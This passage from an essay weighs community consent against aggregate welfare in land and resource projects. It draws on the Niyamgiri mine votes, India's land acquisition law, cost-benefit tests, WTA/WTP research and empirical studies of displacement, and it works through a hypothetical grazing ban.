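The assemblies met between 18 July and 19 August, with paramilitary troops standing by, and every one rejected the mine unanimously. Down To Earth's *Battle for Niyamgiri* describes them village by village. In Serkapadi, 38 of the 46 adults spoke against the mine, one after another. Fifteen of 16 voters came to the meeting in Palberi, and 12 of 16 in Jarapa. In Ijurupa, 15 cars full of officials and a crowd of journalists came to hear four people from one family.

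These electorates were tiny. The state owns the bauxite as a trustee for all of Odisha's roughly 42 million people, but none of the lists under discussion included the wider population. Mines and Communities, a website that follows mining disputes, quotes Odisha's tribal welfare secretary as saying that one village's refusal would have the same effect on the project as twelve. Under that rule, the family in Ijurupa could have stopped the mine alone. Adding villages could only have made a refusal more likely, which helps explain why the mine's opponents wanted a longer list.

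The two sides also disagreed about what the villages had been asked. The court's order referred to worship near Hundaljali, a hilltop about 10 kilometres from the proposed mine, but the villagers claimed religious rights over the entire range. A Vedanta official told Down To Earth that no assembly had discussed whether mining would affect worship at Hundaljali itself. One of the company's directors told shareholders that the law gave communities "a right to consultation, not to veto". The environment ministry nonetheless treated the villages' answer as a refusal and rejected the project.

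The refusal held for 13 years. In September 2026, Vedanta's chairman asked Odisha's chief minister to revive the mine and said that the government had promised to help with permissions, according to Business Standard's *Tribals vow to oppose renewed mining push in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills* (2026). Community leaders replied that their position had not changed. A local activist said that new forums were forming to support mining while leaders of the resistance were in jail. It is fair to ask again after 13 years, since some of today's adults were children in 2013. But repeated votes favor the company, which can try again after each loss, because the community would lose the hill permanently if it agreed even once.

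### Who speaks for a community

Asking for consent at Niyamgiri was simple in one respect, because adults spoke for themselves. At Kesarpadi, 33 of 36 adults attended the meeting, 23 of them women, according to the India Environment Portal's *Palli sabha rejects bauxite mining in Niyamgiri hills*. Most plans affect too many people for one meeting, so a ministry looks for somebody who can answer on their behalf.

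Rival leaders may both claim the right to consent for a community. The company planning the Coastal GasLink gas pipeline across British Columbia signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route, but hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, one of the peoples concerned, refused consent. The elected councils hold their powers under a Canadian statute and mainly govern reserves, while the chiefs claim authority under Wet'suwet'en law over a far larger territory. Each side had a serious argument. An outsider who chooses between such leaders takes a side in the community's internal politics, even without meaning to.

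A customary leader may not use the position well. In *Chiefs* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, Tristan Reed and James Robinson studied Sierra Leone, where only certain families may supply a chief. They found worse schooling, health and employment in places where fewer families compete for the post. Yet people there showed more respect for the chief's authority, probably because they depended on the chief for land and favours. A show of loyalty at a public meeting is therefore weak evidence that a chief represents people's interests. A company that needs only one signature has a strong incentive to reward the person who signs. Development economists call the wider danger elite capture, in which a few powerful people negotiate for the group and keep much of the benefit.

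Asking every household is better, but it can leave out half the adults. In *Participatory Exclusions, Community Forestry, and Gender* (2001), Bina Agarwal studied village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Many allowed only one member per household, usually a man. When such groups agreed on the village's behalf to close a forest so that it could recover, women often had to walk further for firewood, though many of them had not agreed to the closure.

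Lists of landholders can also easily miss seasonal users, who may be elsewhere when officials count. Indian government guidelines quoted in the Niyamgiri judgment describe pastoralists as "a floating population" and tell district officials to help them file their claims. In the pasture case, suppose that only 350 of the 2,000 herders hold grazing permits in their own names, and that these include all 300 who do not refuse the ban. The ministry could then announce that 86% of permit holders accept the ban, without bribing or threatening anyone.

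Even a fair vote leaves a minority. If 1,700 herders had agreed and 300 refused, the 300 would lose the same pasture as everyone else. The freedom to leave the group would not help them much, because leaving the pasture is what they are trying to avoid. *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (Chandran Kukathas, 1992) treats that freedom as the main protection for people inside a group. A better protection is to separate what the group holds together from what each person holds alone. The herders' assembly could release part of the common pasture but could not sign away a widow's house. This would also protect the opposite minority, the 300 herders who might want flats in town. They should be able to take them even though most of their neighbours refuse to go.

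### How many must agree

Requiring everybody's agreement would avoid these worries about minorities, but it would also let any one person block everyone else. Suppose that each of 2,000 herders has a 99.9% chance of accepting a generous offer, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is only about 14%. If each has a 99% chance, it falls to about two in a billion. Some owners will also refuse in order to get a higher price. If a railway needs 50 plots and would be worth $1 million more than the plots cost, the last owner to sign can demand most of that million. Economists call this the holdout problem.

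A threshold below 100% limits the damage holdouts can do, but it also overrules people who simply do not want to sell. From outside, the two groups are hard to tell apart. The herders' refusal is clearly not a holdout problem, though, since 85% of them refuse. Even a bare majority would require 1,001 herders to accept, and the ministry has at most 300.

India's colonial land law of 1894 did not require owners' consent, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Explained*. The law that replaced it, the Parliament of India's *The Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition* (2013), requires prior consent from 80% of affected families when the state takes land for a private company, and from 70% for a public-private partnership. Neither threshold applies when the government takes land for its own use. A family loses just as much when its fields become a government reservoir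 as when they become a cement quarry, though it seems reasonable to ask for more agreement when a private company will profit.

The law also counts the consent of only some affected families. Its definition of affected families includes tenants, farm labourers, sharecroppers and people who live by gathering forest produce. But the 80% and 70% thresholds cover only families who lose land or other immovable property, or land the government had assigned to them. A landlord's consent therefore counts towards the threshold, while the people who work the land have no say, although they can claim help with resettlement.

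The Supreme Court enforced the law strictly in November 2026. *Bibol Toppo vs State Of Odisha* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Odisha set out to take land in three villages for Dalmia Cement, which already held a mining lease. Both local councils unanimously rejected the proposal in January 2020, but the state went ahead. The High Court dismissed the residents' challenge, partly because it thought they had not shown a link to the land. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling (Thyagarajan, *Supreme Court quashes Odisha's 2021 land acquisition for Dalmia Cement mining project*). It held that the state needed the consent of 80% of families before it examined the proposal, and could not collect it later. Because the villages lie in an area with special constitutional protection for tribes, the state also needed the village assemblies' consent.

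Of the two requirements, the count of families protects people who might lose out in an assembly that a few leaders dominate, while the assembly can defend common land that appears in no family's title. The victory is limited. *'Not even paper consent'* (Nitnaware, 2026) points out that the state can start again if it follows the law. The judgment also concerned the taking of land, and India's rules for clearing forest are a separate dispute. According to *Campaign for Survival and Dignity condemns tribal ministry's latest stand* (Nitnaware, 2026), forest dwellers' groups have accused the tribal affairs ministry of denying that clearing forest requires village consent, although in 2013 the ministry wanted more villages to vote at Niyamgiri.

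Japan's Land Readjustment Act of 1954 allows dissenters to be overruled, but they can stay in the neighbourhood. Owners in a badly laid-out district pool their plots. Each gives up some land for roads and for sale to cover the costs, and gets back a smaller plot, usually close to the old one. When an owners' association runs the project, two-thirds of the owners and two-thirds of the leaseholders must agree, and they must hold two-thirds of the land. A city can run its own project without that vote. A family that puts in 300 square metres and gives up 30% gets back 210, so it comes out ahead if the price per square metre rises by more than 43%. Overruling such a family is easier to defend than overruling the herders, because the family keeps a home in the same neighbourhood and shares in the gain, while the grazing ban doesn't leave the herders even a smaller pasture.

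### People who cannot be asked

Future generations cannot consent, because they do not exist yet. The all-affected principle would still seem to give them most of the votes, since the ban could affect people for centuries. But their interests would conflict, because some will live on the flood plain and others would have inherited the herds. A further difficulty, which Derek Parfit raised in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that a big policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. A child born in the town ten years after the ban might never have existed without it, and so can hardly complain that it made them worse off.

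Some governments appoint a person to speak for future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and can make recommendations but has no veto. That seems about the right amount of power, because nobody can check whether the commissioner has correctly guessed what people will want in 2100. Nobody could check an AI model's simulation of those people either. It is safer to prefer plans that later generations could undo.

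Uncontacted peoples exist now and have views, but asking for those views could expose them to deadly diseases. The Mashco Piro, who hunt and gather in the forests of south-eastern Peru, are thought to be the largest such group in the world, and they have little immunity to outsiders' diseases. Peru created a reserve in 2002 that covers part of their territory, and sold large areas outside it as logging concessions. In 2016 it agreed to expand the reserve. According to Mathieson's *Peru blocks the protection of 'uncontacted' Indigenous peoples' territory* (2026), the government commission responsible for such land rejected the expansion in November 2026, along with a report it had approved a decade earlier. Two months before the rejection, Indigenous representatives and a legal charity had brought a case over the Mashco Piro's land to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Mathieson quotes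 only critics of the decision, so the commission's reasons are unclear.

An Indigenous federation in the region and the campaign group Survival International both oppose the decision on the Mashco Piro's behalf. The Mashco Piro chose neither group, but the groups' case does not depend on that. People who have endured considerable hardship to avoid outsiders for generations have given fairly good evidence that they do not want a logging road. Nobody can safely ask them, and their silence cannot count as permission because it meets none of Simmons's conditions. A rule that nobody may enter without consent would protect them without a spokesperson, but it would not settle how far their territory extends, which was the question before the commission.

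## Aggregate welfare and the case for overriding refusal

Requiring local consent before changing a place protects the people who live there, but it may leave others worse off. If the ministry drops the grazing ban because 1,700 herders refuse it, 100,000 people downstream each go without $60 a year and keep living with floods and dust.

Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally, wherever people live and however long their families have lived there. They argue that the ban would produce more welfare than leaving the pasture alone, and that a local veto would let a few people deny this gain to everyone else. They conclude that the ministry should listen to the herders, who may know how to improve the plan, but should go ahead even without their permission.

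*Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who defended the premise about equality by arguing that equal concern for people simply means giving "equal weight to their interests". The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar view through a thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, in which an impartial observer chooses for a society as if they had an equal chance of becoming anyone in it. In the basin, that means 1 chance in 51 of being a herder and 50 in 51 of living downstream. The observer would care a great deal about how much the herders lose, but would have no reason to let the herders alone decide.

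The argument is strongest when the people who would benefit are poor. Leaving things as they are also harms people without their consent. A family that loses its home to a reservoir can protest in front of cameras, but a farmer who loses a crop to drought because nobody built the dam that would have supplied canal water may never connect the loss to somebody else's refusal.

Vetoes also do more damage when every community has one. Suppose a region has 51 communities of 2,000 people with similar incomes, and the government has 51 plans. Each plan costs one community $1,500 a person and gives everyone else $60. If each community can block the plan that hurts it, none goes ahead. If they all go ahead, each person loses $1,500 once, gains $60 fifty times, and ends up $1,500 better off. *Separateness of persons* explains how Derek Parfit used the same kind of reasoning about years of life. Giving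 one person an extra year seems better than giving everyone else in a community of just over a million an extra minute. But if the community chooses the extra year once for each member, everyone gains one year when they could have gained two.

This is a good argument if the plans really do produce the larger total and if communities really do take turns losing.

### When the winners could pay the losers

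In the 1930s, many economists wanted to judge policies without comparing one person's happiness with another's, because nobody knew how to measure the difference. The Pareto test avoids the comparison. A change passes if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Almost no public project passes this test, and the grazing ban doesn't either.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test in 1939. A plan passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, recounts that Kaldor thought an economist had only to show that everyone else could fully compensate the landowners and still gain, and that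 whether to compensate them was "a political question". The grazing ban passes easily on the ministry's figures, because the people downstream could pay the herders $3 million and keep another $3 million.

The obvious objection is that compensation does not help the herders unless somebody actually pays it. If the winners do pay, the looser test is unnecessary, because nobody loses and the plan passes the Pareto test. If they don't, the herders have only the possibility of compensation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a meager consolation".

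The test can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose that under an old policy a herder has two cheeses and a farmer has one sack of rice, while under a new policy the herder has one cheese and the farmer has two sacks. Both would rather have one cheese and one sack than two of either. The new policy passes the test because the farmer could give the herder a sack, leaving the herder better off than under the old policy and the farmer no worse off. But once the new policy is in force, going back also passes, because the herder could then give the farmer a cheese, leaving the farmer better off than under the new policy and the herder no worse off. Each policy therefore counts as an improvement on the other.

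Scitovsky's remedy was to count a change as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. Choi (2023) notes a drawback: economists can then rank fewer pairs of policies. Paul Samuelson thought the remedy was still too weak because it compares only one way of sharing out the goods under each policy. He wanted to compare every possible distribution, a much harder standard to meet.

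### Three sums for one pasture

Scitovsky's contradiction cannot arise when money is the only good. But a monetary total depends on other assumptions, and changing them changes the verdict on the grazing ban.

| How to measure gains and losses | Gain downstream | Herders' loss | Does the ban pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in income | $6.0 million | $3.0 million | Yes |
| Same, but with the herders' loss set at the payment each would accept ($4,000 a year) | $6.0 million | $8.0 million | No |
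| Change in the logarithm of income | 995 | 2,773 | No |

The first row treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, as the Kaldor–Hicks test does. Hendren (2020) points out that the test is mathematically the same as giving everyone's dollars a weight of one.

The last row assumes that welfare depends only on income, and that doubling an income always adds the same amount of welfare. Each person downstream gains ln(6,060/6,000), or about 0.00995, and each herder loses ln(2,000/500), or about 1.386. One herder's loss equals the gains of 139 people downstream, compared with 25 in dollars. There are only 50 people downstream for each herder, so the ban lowers total welfare. On this measure, Harsanyi's impartial observer would reject the ban, because the small chance of losing three-quarters of an income outweighs the large chance of gaining 1%.

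The ban fails under any formula that counts a dollar lost by a herder for more than two dollars gained downstream. Some economists use distributional weighting, which counts gains and losses for more when they fall on poorer people. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the practice on the grounds that a dollar is worth less to people as their incomes rise. The herders earn a third as much as the people downstream, so a simple weight of three would turn their $3 million loss into $9 million.

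Weighting does not always favour those who refuse. If the people downstream lived on $1,000 a year and still gained $60 each, their total gain on the logarithmic measure would be about 5,827, and the ban would pass comfortably. It would fail if their income were above about $2,100, which is close to what the herders earn.

Choi defends unweighted sums. He argues that people who call them biased towards the rich overlook that the rich usually pay more of the tax that funds public projects. Many economists think governments should choose the projects with the largest gains and help the poor through taxes and benefits. But taxes and benefits have their own costs, because they change how much people work. In *Efficient Welfare Weights*, Hendren (2019) concluded from US tax returns that, because of these costs, even a test of efficiency should give more weight to gains for the poor than to gains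 for the rich. The right weights for the basin may be different, but the ministry cannot assume that it could take the herders' income now and restore it later at no extra cost.

Even if every forecast were correct, an AI agent told only to maximise welfare could therefore recommend or reject the ban, depending on which measure of welfare somebody chose for it.

### The price of giving something up

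The middle row uses willingness to accept, the least payment for which a person would give something up. Economists often use willingness to pay instead, here the most a herder would pay to keep the pasture. The two amounts can differ greatly. A herder who earns $2,000 a year cannot pay $4,000 to keep grazing, but might reasonably refuse to stop for less than that. The payment would have to replace $1,500 of income and make up for losing a home and a way of life, if money can do that at all.

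In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for, then ask others what they would pay for one. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies comparing these selling and buying prices. On average, the selling price was about seven times the buying price, though a few extreme results raised the average and the median ratio was 2.6. The ratio was about 3 for ordinary private goods and about 10 for public goods and others that people don't normally buy. For the siting of unwanted facilities, such as nuclear waste stores, it was about 4, based on only four experiments.

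Horowitz and McConnell found that experiments with real money did not produce significantly smaller gaps than hypothetical ones, which is evidence against the idea that people ask for too much in surveys because they never have to go through with the deal. A later review, Tunçel and Hammitt's *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (2014), also concluded that weak survey methods could not explain the whole gap. Its overall ratio was lower, at about 3.3, with about 6.2 for environmental goods. In studies that rewarded people for stating their true price, Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps, whereas Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones. Tunçel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps among people with experience of valuing the good, but few herders have that experience with pasture because few have ever sold one.

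The cause of the gap is also uncertain. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that losses hurt more than equal gains please. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) found the gap again when 4,000 US adults were asked about lotteries, but found little sign that it was related to loss aversion. So a herder might plausibly ask for $4,000, but the ministry should not treat a stated price as an exact measure of welfare.

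Which measure is right depends partly on who is entitled to the pasture. If it belongs to the herders, the people downstream have to buy it from them, and their $6 million gain is less than the $8 million price. If the ban is already in force, the herders have to buy the pasture back. They could offer at most the $4 million in income they would regain, less than the $6 million the people downstream would lose. Neither side can afford to buy out the other, so whichever arrangement comes first stays in place.

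Hicks's version of the test makes this worse. Under it, a change passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. The herders could not pay enough to stop the ban, and the people downstream could not pay enough to stop its repeal, so both the ban and its repeal pass.

In *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, Hammitt (2015) sensibly concludes that when some people gain and others lose, it is more useful to ask directly whether the benefits justify the harms than to bury the question in a technical debate about measures.

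### Who lost from India's dams

In 1948, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told people losing their homes to the Hirakud Dam, "If you are to suffer, you should suffer in the interest of the country." India had more than 4,000 large dams by 2007, when Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande estimated in *Dams* who had gained and who had lost from them.

Duflo and Pande used river slopes to estimate the effects of dams, because richer and faster-growing states can afford to build more dams, which makes a simple comparison of places with and without them misleading. Irrigation dams work best on a gentle slope, since water doesn't flow easily through canals on flat land and fast water erodes the canals. Within a state, districts with gently sloping rivers therefore got more dams for engineering reasons. They predicted the number of dams in each district from its river slopes and the pace of dam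 building, then examined how harvests and poverty changed as the predicted number rose. They had yearly crop data for 271 districts from 1971 to 1999 and poverty data for 374 districts in five separate years.

Each dam raised crop production in a neighbouring district downstream by about 0.34%, and harvests there suffered less in dry years. The district that contained the dam had no clear gain in production, and its harvests became more dependent on rain. One likely reason is that officials often restrict water use upstream to fill the reservoir.

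Rural poverty rose by 0.77 percentage points in a district for each dam located there and fell by 0.15 points for each dam upstream. A dam has 1.75 districts downstream on average, so the downstream fall offset only about a third of the rise in the dam's own district. In the working-paper version, Duflo and Pande concluded that large dams were a marginally cost-effective investment but had increased poverty overall. Like the grazing ban, India's dams could pass a cost-benefit test measured in money while making poor people worse off.

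The poverty results are less certain than the crop results. Stricter controls for trends that might have existed anyway reduced the estimated rise in poverty near each dam to 0.25 points, which was too imprecise to rule out zero. The method also misses benefits spread across a whole state, such as any fall in food prices. But it measures the effect of dams in suitable places, so dams that politicians put in unsuitable ones may have done worse.

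Compensation should have been fairly easy, because everyone could see who was upstream and who was downstream. The law offered cash for land, but officials usually ignored people without land or formal title, and the cash was rarely enough to buy similar land elsewhere. The state could have charged the farmers who received the water and used the money to compensate the losers, but its water charges often failed to cover even the cost of running the canals.

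Duflo and Pande also found that the rise in poverty was only about half as large in districts where British rulers had not put landlords in charge of land and taxes. They suggest that people in those districts were better able to organise and demand compensation. If so, communities do not take turns losing the way they did in the example of the 51 plans, because people who are too weak to get compensation for one project are likely to be too weak to avoid the next.

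### Separate people

Even if the ministry measured welfare perfectly and the ban produced the larger total, John Rawls would object that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone can reasonably put up with a painful visit to the dentist to avoid a worse toothache later, but the people who lose the pasture are not the ones who enjoy the drier streets. Robert Nozick similarly argued that a person used for the benefit of others does not get "some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

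Utilitarians reply that the people downstream are separate individuals too, each with only one life. If nobody had to accept a loss for someone else's benefit without a greater gain in return, governments could not tax the rich to help the poor. *Separateness of persons* therefore argues that the objection relies on an egoistic assumption that other people's gains should not matter to the people who lose out.

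In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Chappell also rejects the charge that utilitarians see people as interchangeable containers of happiness. He argues that utilitarians can value each person's welfare separately, so that a loss remains regrettable for that person's sake even when a larger gain outweighs it. This seems a good answer to Rawls's charge as worded, but regret does little to help the herders. The comparison with tax is also weaker than it looks, because an ordinary income tax takes part of a good income and leaves the taxpayer with a livelihood, whereas the ban takes 75% of a low income and ends the work that produced it.

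T. M. Scanlon gives an example in which adding up benefits seems plainly wrong. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to interrupt the broadcast of a football match. Most people think the station should help him however many people are watching. By analogy, perhaps no number of $60 gains would justify taking a herder's livelihood.

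Parfit suggested instead that Jones has priority because he is much worse off than the viewers. Both explanations lead to the same conclusion about the pasture, but they lead to different conclusions when the people with small losses or gains are poor. Taking a dollar from each of a billion poor people to make one rich person a billionaire is clearly wrong, and it is hard to explain why without adding up the small losses. Parfit's view therefore seems better than refusing to add at all. It gives the herders strong protection against people who earn three times as much, but much less against people who are as poor as they are.

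Nozick's own alternative treats rights as constraints. A right limits what anyone may do to its holder, even to bring about more good or to prevent more violations of the same right elsewhere. The ministry would not be allowed to take one community's land to save two others from losing theirs. Utilitarians find it odd to forbid the choice that leads to the fewest such losses if losing one's land is so bad. Nozick answers that people are not resources for each other's use.

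But this answer protects the herders only if they have a right to graze in a way that floods other people's homes. Nozick thought that people also have rights against damage to their property, so rights may limit both sides. He allowed a community to prohibit risky activities if it compensates the people whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. Someone who takes rights as seriously as Nozick did might therefore accept the grazing ban, but only with compensation. The separateness of persons does not by itself give anyone a veto, and *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* points out that Rawls and Nozick drew very different politics from it.

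### If the ministry pays in full

The ministry could collect $4 million of the $6 million gained downstream and pay each herder $2,000 a year. A herder would then have $2,500 a year, compared with $2,000 now, and each person downstream would still be $20 better off. If income were all the herders stood to lose, most of them would probably agree, and the ministry would not need to override anyone.

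The ministry could pay each herder at most $3,000 from the gains. If the herders would accept no less than $4,000 each, it cannot obtain their consent this way, but the ban also fails the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners could not compensate the losers. The test therefore has a rather small role in justifying an override, since a plan passes only if the winners could in principle pay for consent. If a ministry claims that its plan passes but that consent would cost too much, its report is probably using a different measure of the herders' loss from the one the herders use in negotiations.

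There are exceptions. A few holdouts can demand more than their real loss. The money may also be hard to collect, as it was from farmers who used India's canals. And the herders may not trust a government to pay them every year for decades. The ministry could then put the money into a fund the herders control before closing the pasture.

Some people refuse any price. Horowitz and McConnell excluded one survey from their calculations because 81% of respondents said they would never accept the trade. If the ministry counted such answers as infinite losses, one person could block any plan, however many others it helped. Utilitarians can fairly object that refusing to name a price does not prove a loss is infinite. But an offer of money may not address the reason for a refusal, and it would not have done so for the Dongria Kondh, who worship a deity in the hills that the mine would have dug up.

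Paying for consent is hardest when the people who gain are poor. Suppose that the people downstream live on $1,000 a year, and that a herder really would need $4,000 a year in town to be as well off as on the pasture. Added to the herder's remaining $500 of income, that makes $4,500, so on the logarithmic measure each herder loses ln(4,500/500), or about 2.197, and the herders together lose 4,394. The people downstream gain 5,827. The ban now increases total welfare even if the ministry accepts the herders' own valuation of their loss, but consent would cost $8 million a year and the gains are only $6 million. A lender or a richer region could supply the missing $2 million a year. If nobody does, the ministry has to choose between increasing total welfare and respecting the herders' refusal.

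## What being moved does to people, and whether those who refuse are mistaken

If the herders were mistaken about what moving would do to them, the ministry would not have to choose between total welfare and their refusal. The pasture case assumes that each herder loses $1,500 a year, but officials in real cases often believe that people who leave a hard life on a cold slope will be better off in a town with jobs and a hospital. Whether they will be is partly a question of fact, and researchers have followed displaced people for up to 40 years to answer it. Displacement here means losing a home, land or access to land because of a project, whether or not people physically move.

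### How losing land makes people poor

Michael Cernea, a sociologist at the World Bank, compared field studies of resettlement in many countries and found the same kinds of harm in most of them. *Eight Main Risks* (Cernea 1996) set them out as a checklist that planners could use before a project began. Cernea collected the cases below.

| Risk | How it follows from losing land | A recorded case |
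|---|---|---|
| Landlessness | The land gave the family food and income, and any new plot is often smaller or poorer | Kiambere, Kenya: the average farm shrank from 13 hectares to 6 |
| Joblessness | Labourers and shopkeepers lose the farmers who hired them or bought from them | Talcher, India: unemployment in five villages rose from 9% to 44% |
| Homelessness | The house goes with the land, and its assessed value may not pay for another | Foum-Gleita, Mauritania: only 200 of 881 families managed to rebuild |
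| Marginalisation | Skills that suited the old place are worth less in the new one, so families lose income and standing | Kulekhani, Nepal: most displaced people ended up worse off, partly because their new land was less productive |
| Illness and death | Stress, crowding and unsafe water spread disease | Akosombo, Ghana: the share of people with schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, rose from 1.8% to 75% among adults by the lake |
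| Food insecurity | The old harvests stop before the new fields produce enough | Victoria Dam, Sri Lanka: about 55% of resettled families were still on food stamps long afterwards |
| Loss of common property | Families lose shared pasture, forest and water, for which they hold no title | Rengali, India: the share of families with common grazing fell from 100% to 24% |
| Social disarticulation | Relatives and neighbours who used to help each other end up in different places | A dam project in India: families put off weddings, and villages gave up their harvest feasts |

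These harms add to one another. At Kiambere, families had less than half as much land as before, and each hectare produced 68% less maize. Together, those two changes would cut a family's maize harvest by about 85%. Family income fell by 82%.

Most governments try to prevent such losses by paying for them. Cernea argued that payment alone is never enough, because re-establishing a household and a community costs more than their property would sell for. Officials often pay less than a replacement costs, as they did for India's dams. When hundreds of families look for farms at once, they also push up land prices. People receive nothing for some losses. None of seven projects that displaced people in Odisha between 1950 and 1994 paid for common land, the kind the herders would lose.

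Even generous compensation can run out. Land produces an income every year, but money does so only if somebody invests it well. If the ministry gave each herder three years' income, or $6,000, the payment would cover the yearly loss of $1,500 for four years. To cover it permanently at a return of 5%, each herder would need $30,000 and somewhere safe to invest it. People who have always kept their savings in animals may have little experience of investing money.

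Cernea thought people could be displaced without becoming poor. Several years before the Shuikou reservoir in China flooded its valley, the project terraced the hillsides and planted orchards, so that the trees were nearly ready to bear fruit when people moved. Farmland per person fell by two-thirds, but about 19,700 people made a living from the new crops and earned more than the planners had expected.

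Projects like Shuikou appear to be rare. The anthropologist Thayer Scudder surveyed 50 large dams for *The Future of Large Dams* (2005) and found enough evidence to judge how most resettled people had fared at 44 of them. Living standards improved at three dams, recovered to their old level at five, and fell at 36, or 82%. The dams were not a random sample, and researchers may be more likely to write about disasters than successes, but this bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion. *Resettlement from large dams*, a review by the London research institute IIED, also found mostly bad outcomes in the published research, and found no confirmation there that lenders' improved safeguards had led to better ones.

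A more serious weakness is that comparing people before and after a move does not show what would have happened if they had stayed. Families resettled for India's Sardar Sarovar Dam can be compared with former neighbours who were allowed to stay in the hills. About three decades after moving, the resettled families owned more vehicles, phones and televisions than those neighbours and had better access to schools and hospitals. But the rules for that dam promised land to families who lost theirs, which most schemes do not.

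### Moving to the edge of the city

A lottery solves the comparison problem, because chance alone decides who gets the offer of a move. In 1987, a trade union in Ahmedabad, India, held one for 497 women who lived in slums and rolled cigarettes at home. The 110 winners could rent a new house about 12 kilometres from the city centre for less than half of what the losers paid on average. For *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?* (2016), Barnhardt, Field and Pande tracked down 443 of the women in 2007, 14 years after the houses were ready.

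Of the winners, 34% had never moved in and another 32% had moved in and left again, so only about a third still lived there. The winners had better housing on average, but their incomes, their health and their children's schooling were no better than the losers'. Winners lived further from their adult children and saw them less often. They were also 6 to 9 percentage points less likely to know somebody who would lend to them, depending on what they needed to borrow. When a flood or some other shock hit the city, only losers reported getting help from friends and relatives.

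The averages include winners who never moved, so they understate the move's effect on those who went. But every woman in the lottery had volunteered, and because they worked at home, they had less reason than most people to worry about commuting. If most of these volunteers did not stay in a cheap house, a ministry should expect worse results with people who have already refused. The women also learned something from trying the house that they had not known when they entered the lottery. Those who disliked it could leave, whereas the herders could not return to a closed pasture.

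In Santiago, families had much less choice. Between 1979 and 1984, Chile's military government cleared slums across the city and made the residents homeowners. It moved two-thirds of the families to housing projects, mostly on the outskirts, and rehoused the rest where they already lived. In *Sent Away*, Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera (2026) compared the children of the two groups 40 years later. Those who had been moved had 0.62 fewer years of schooling and earned 10.2% less.

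The government tended to clear slums that were dense, prone to flooding or on valuable land, so simply comparing displaced children with others could have been misleading. In a 2025 draft, Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera estimated how likely each slum was to be cleared, and compared children from slums with similar odds of clearance. By age 60, a displaced child would have lost about $19,000 in earnings, almost twice the cost of the family's new house. Longer distances to jobs, worse neighbourhoods, larger housing projects and the loss of old neighbours accounted for roughly two-thirds of the earnings gap. A new metro station near the housing projects later narrowed that gap by 20% to 40%.

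Both groups in the Santiago study received a house, so it does not show that the children would have been better off if the government had left the slums alone. *No Place Like Home?* (Bryan, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It surveyed families in Addis Ababa who had lived within 180 metres of the edge of a cleared area, some inside it and some outside. The city had evicted those inside with little or no warning in 2017 and 2018, and had offered most of them subsidised flats or other public housing further out.

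About four years after the evictions, the evicted families earned roughly 25% more per person than the families who stayed. More of their members had jobs, and their homes and surroundings were better. But higher rent, mortgage and transport costs took up over 90% of the extra earnings. Evicted people were also lonelier and less satisfied with their social ties. The social damage was smaller for families who happened to end up near their old neighbours, and Bryan and colleagues estimate that it would disappear if about half of the neighbours ended up within a kilometre. They also calculate that the cleared land was worth about $33,000 per evicted household, compared with $11,500 paid in compensation, so the city could have afforded to compensate them better.

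This is good evidence against the view that forced moves always ruin people. It is also compatible with the results from Santiago, since moving families to better housing may be better than leaving a slum as it is but worse than rebuilding it on the spot. That suggests that the ministry should compare the town with a pasture that has working wells and a clinic, as well as with the pasture as it is now. The herders would also lose their work if they lost their pasture, whereas a tailor evicted in Addis Ababa can still work as a tailor after moving five kilometres.

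### Gains from moves nobody chose

The strongest evidence that people can be wrong to stay comes from a volcanic eruption in Iceland's Westman Islands. It began on 23 January 1973 at the edge of a prosperous fishing town, and all 5,200 inhabitants fled within hours. Lava and ash destroyed about a third of the houses, and which houses the lava reached was largely a matter of luck. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2016) used 34 years of tax records to compare people whose houses were destroyed with people whose houses survived. Of those who lost their houses, 42% did not return, compared with 27% of the others.

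People under 25 who moved because of the eruption earned about $27,000 a year more as a result and had almost four more years of schooling. The earnings figure comes from comparing people who were under 25 at the time. Those from destroyed houses went on to earn about $3,000 a year more than the rest and were about 11 percentage points more likely to have moved away. If moving explains the whole difference in earnings, the average gain for each extra person who moved was roughly $3,000 divided by 0.11. This division also magnifies errors, so an error of $1,000 in the $3,000 figure changes the result by about $9,000. In the version published in 2022, Nakamura and colleagues warn that the estimates are large but very uncertain.

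The parents did not share in the gains, and their earnings fell slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Emi Nakamura said in Columbia Business School's *The Gift of Moving* (2018) that the island suited people who were good at fishing, which paid very well, but made poor use of "a future computer whiz or a great legal mind". A child could still train for another career, while a 45-year-old skipper mostly could not. The children's gains therefore depended on a decision by parents who had no financial reason to leave.

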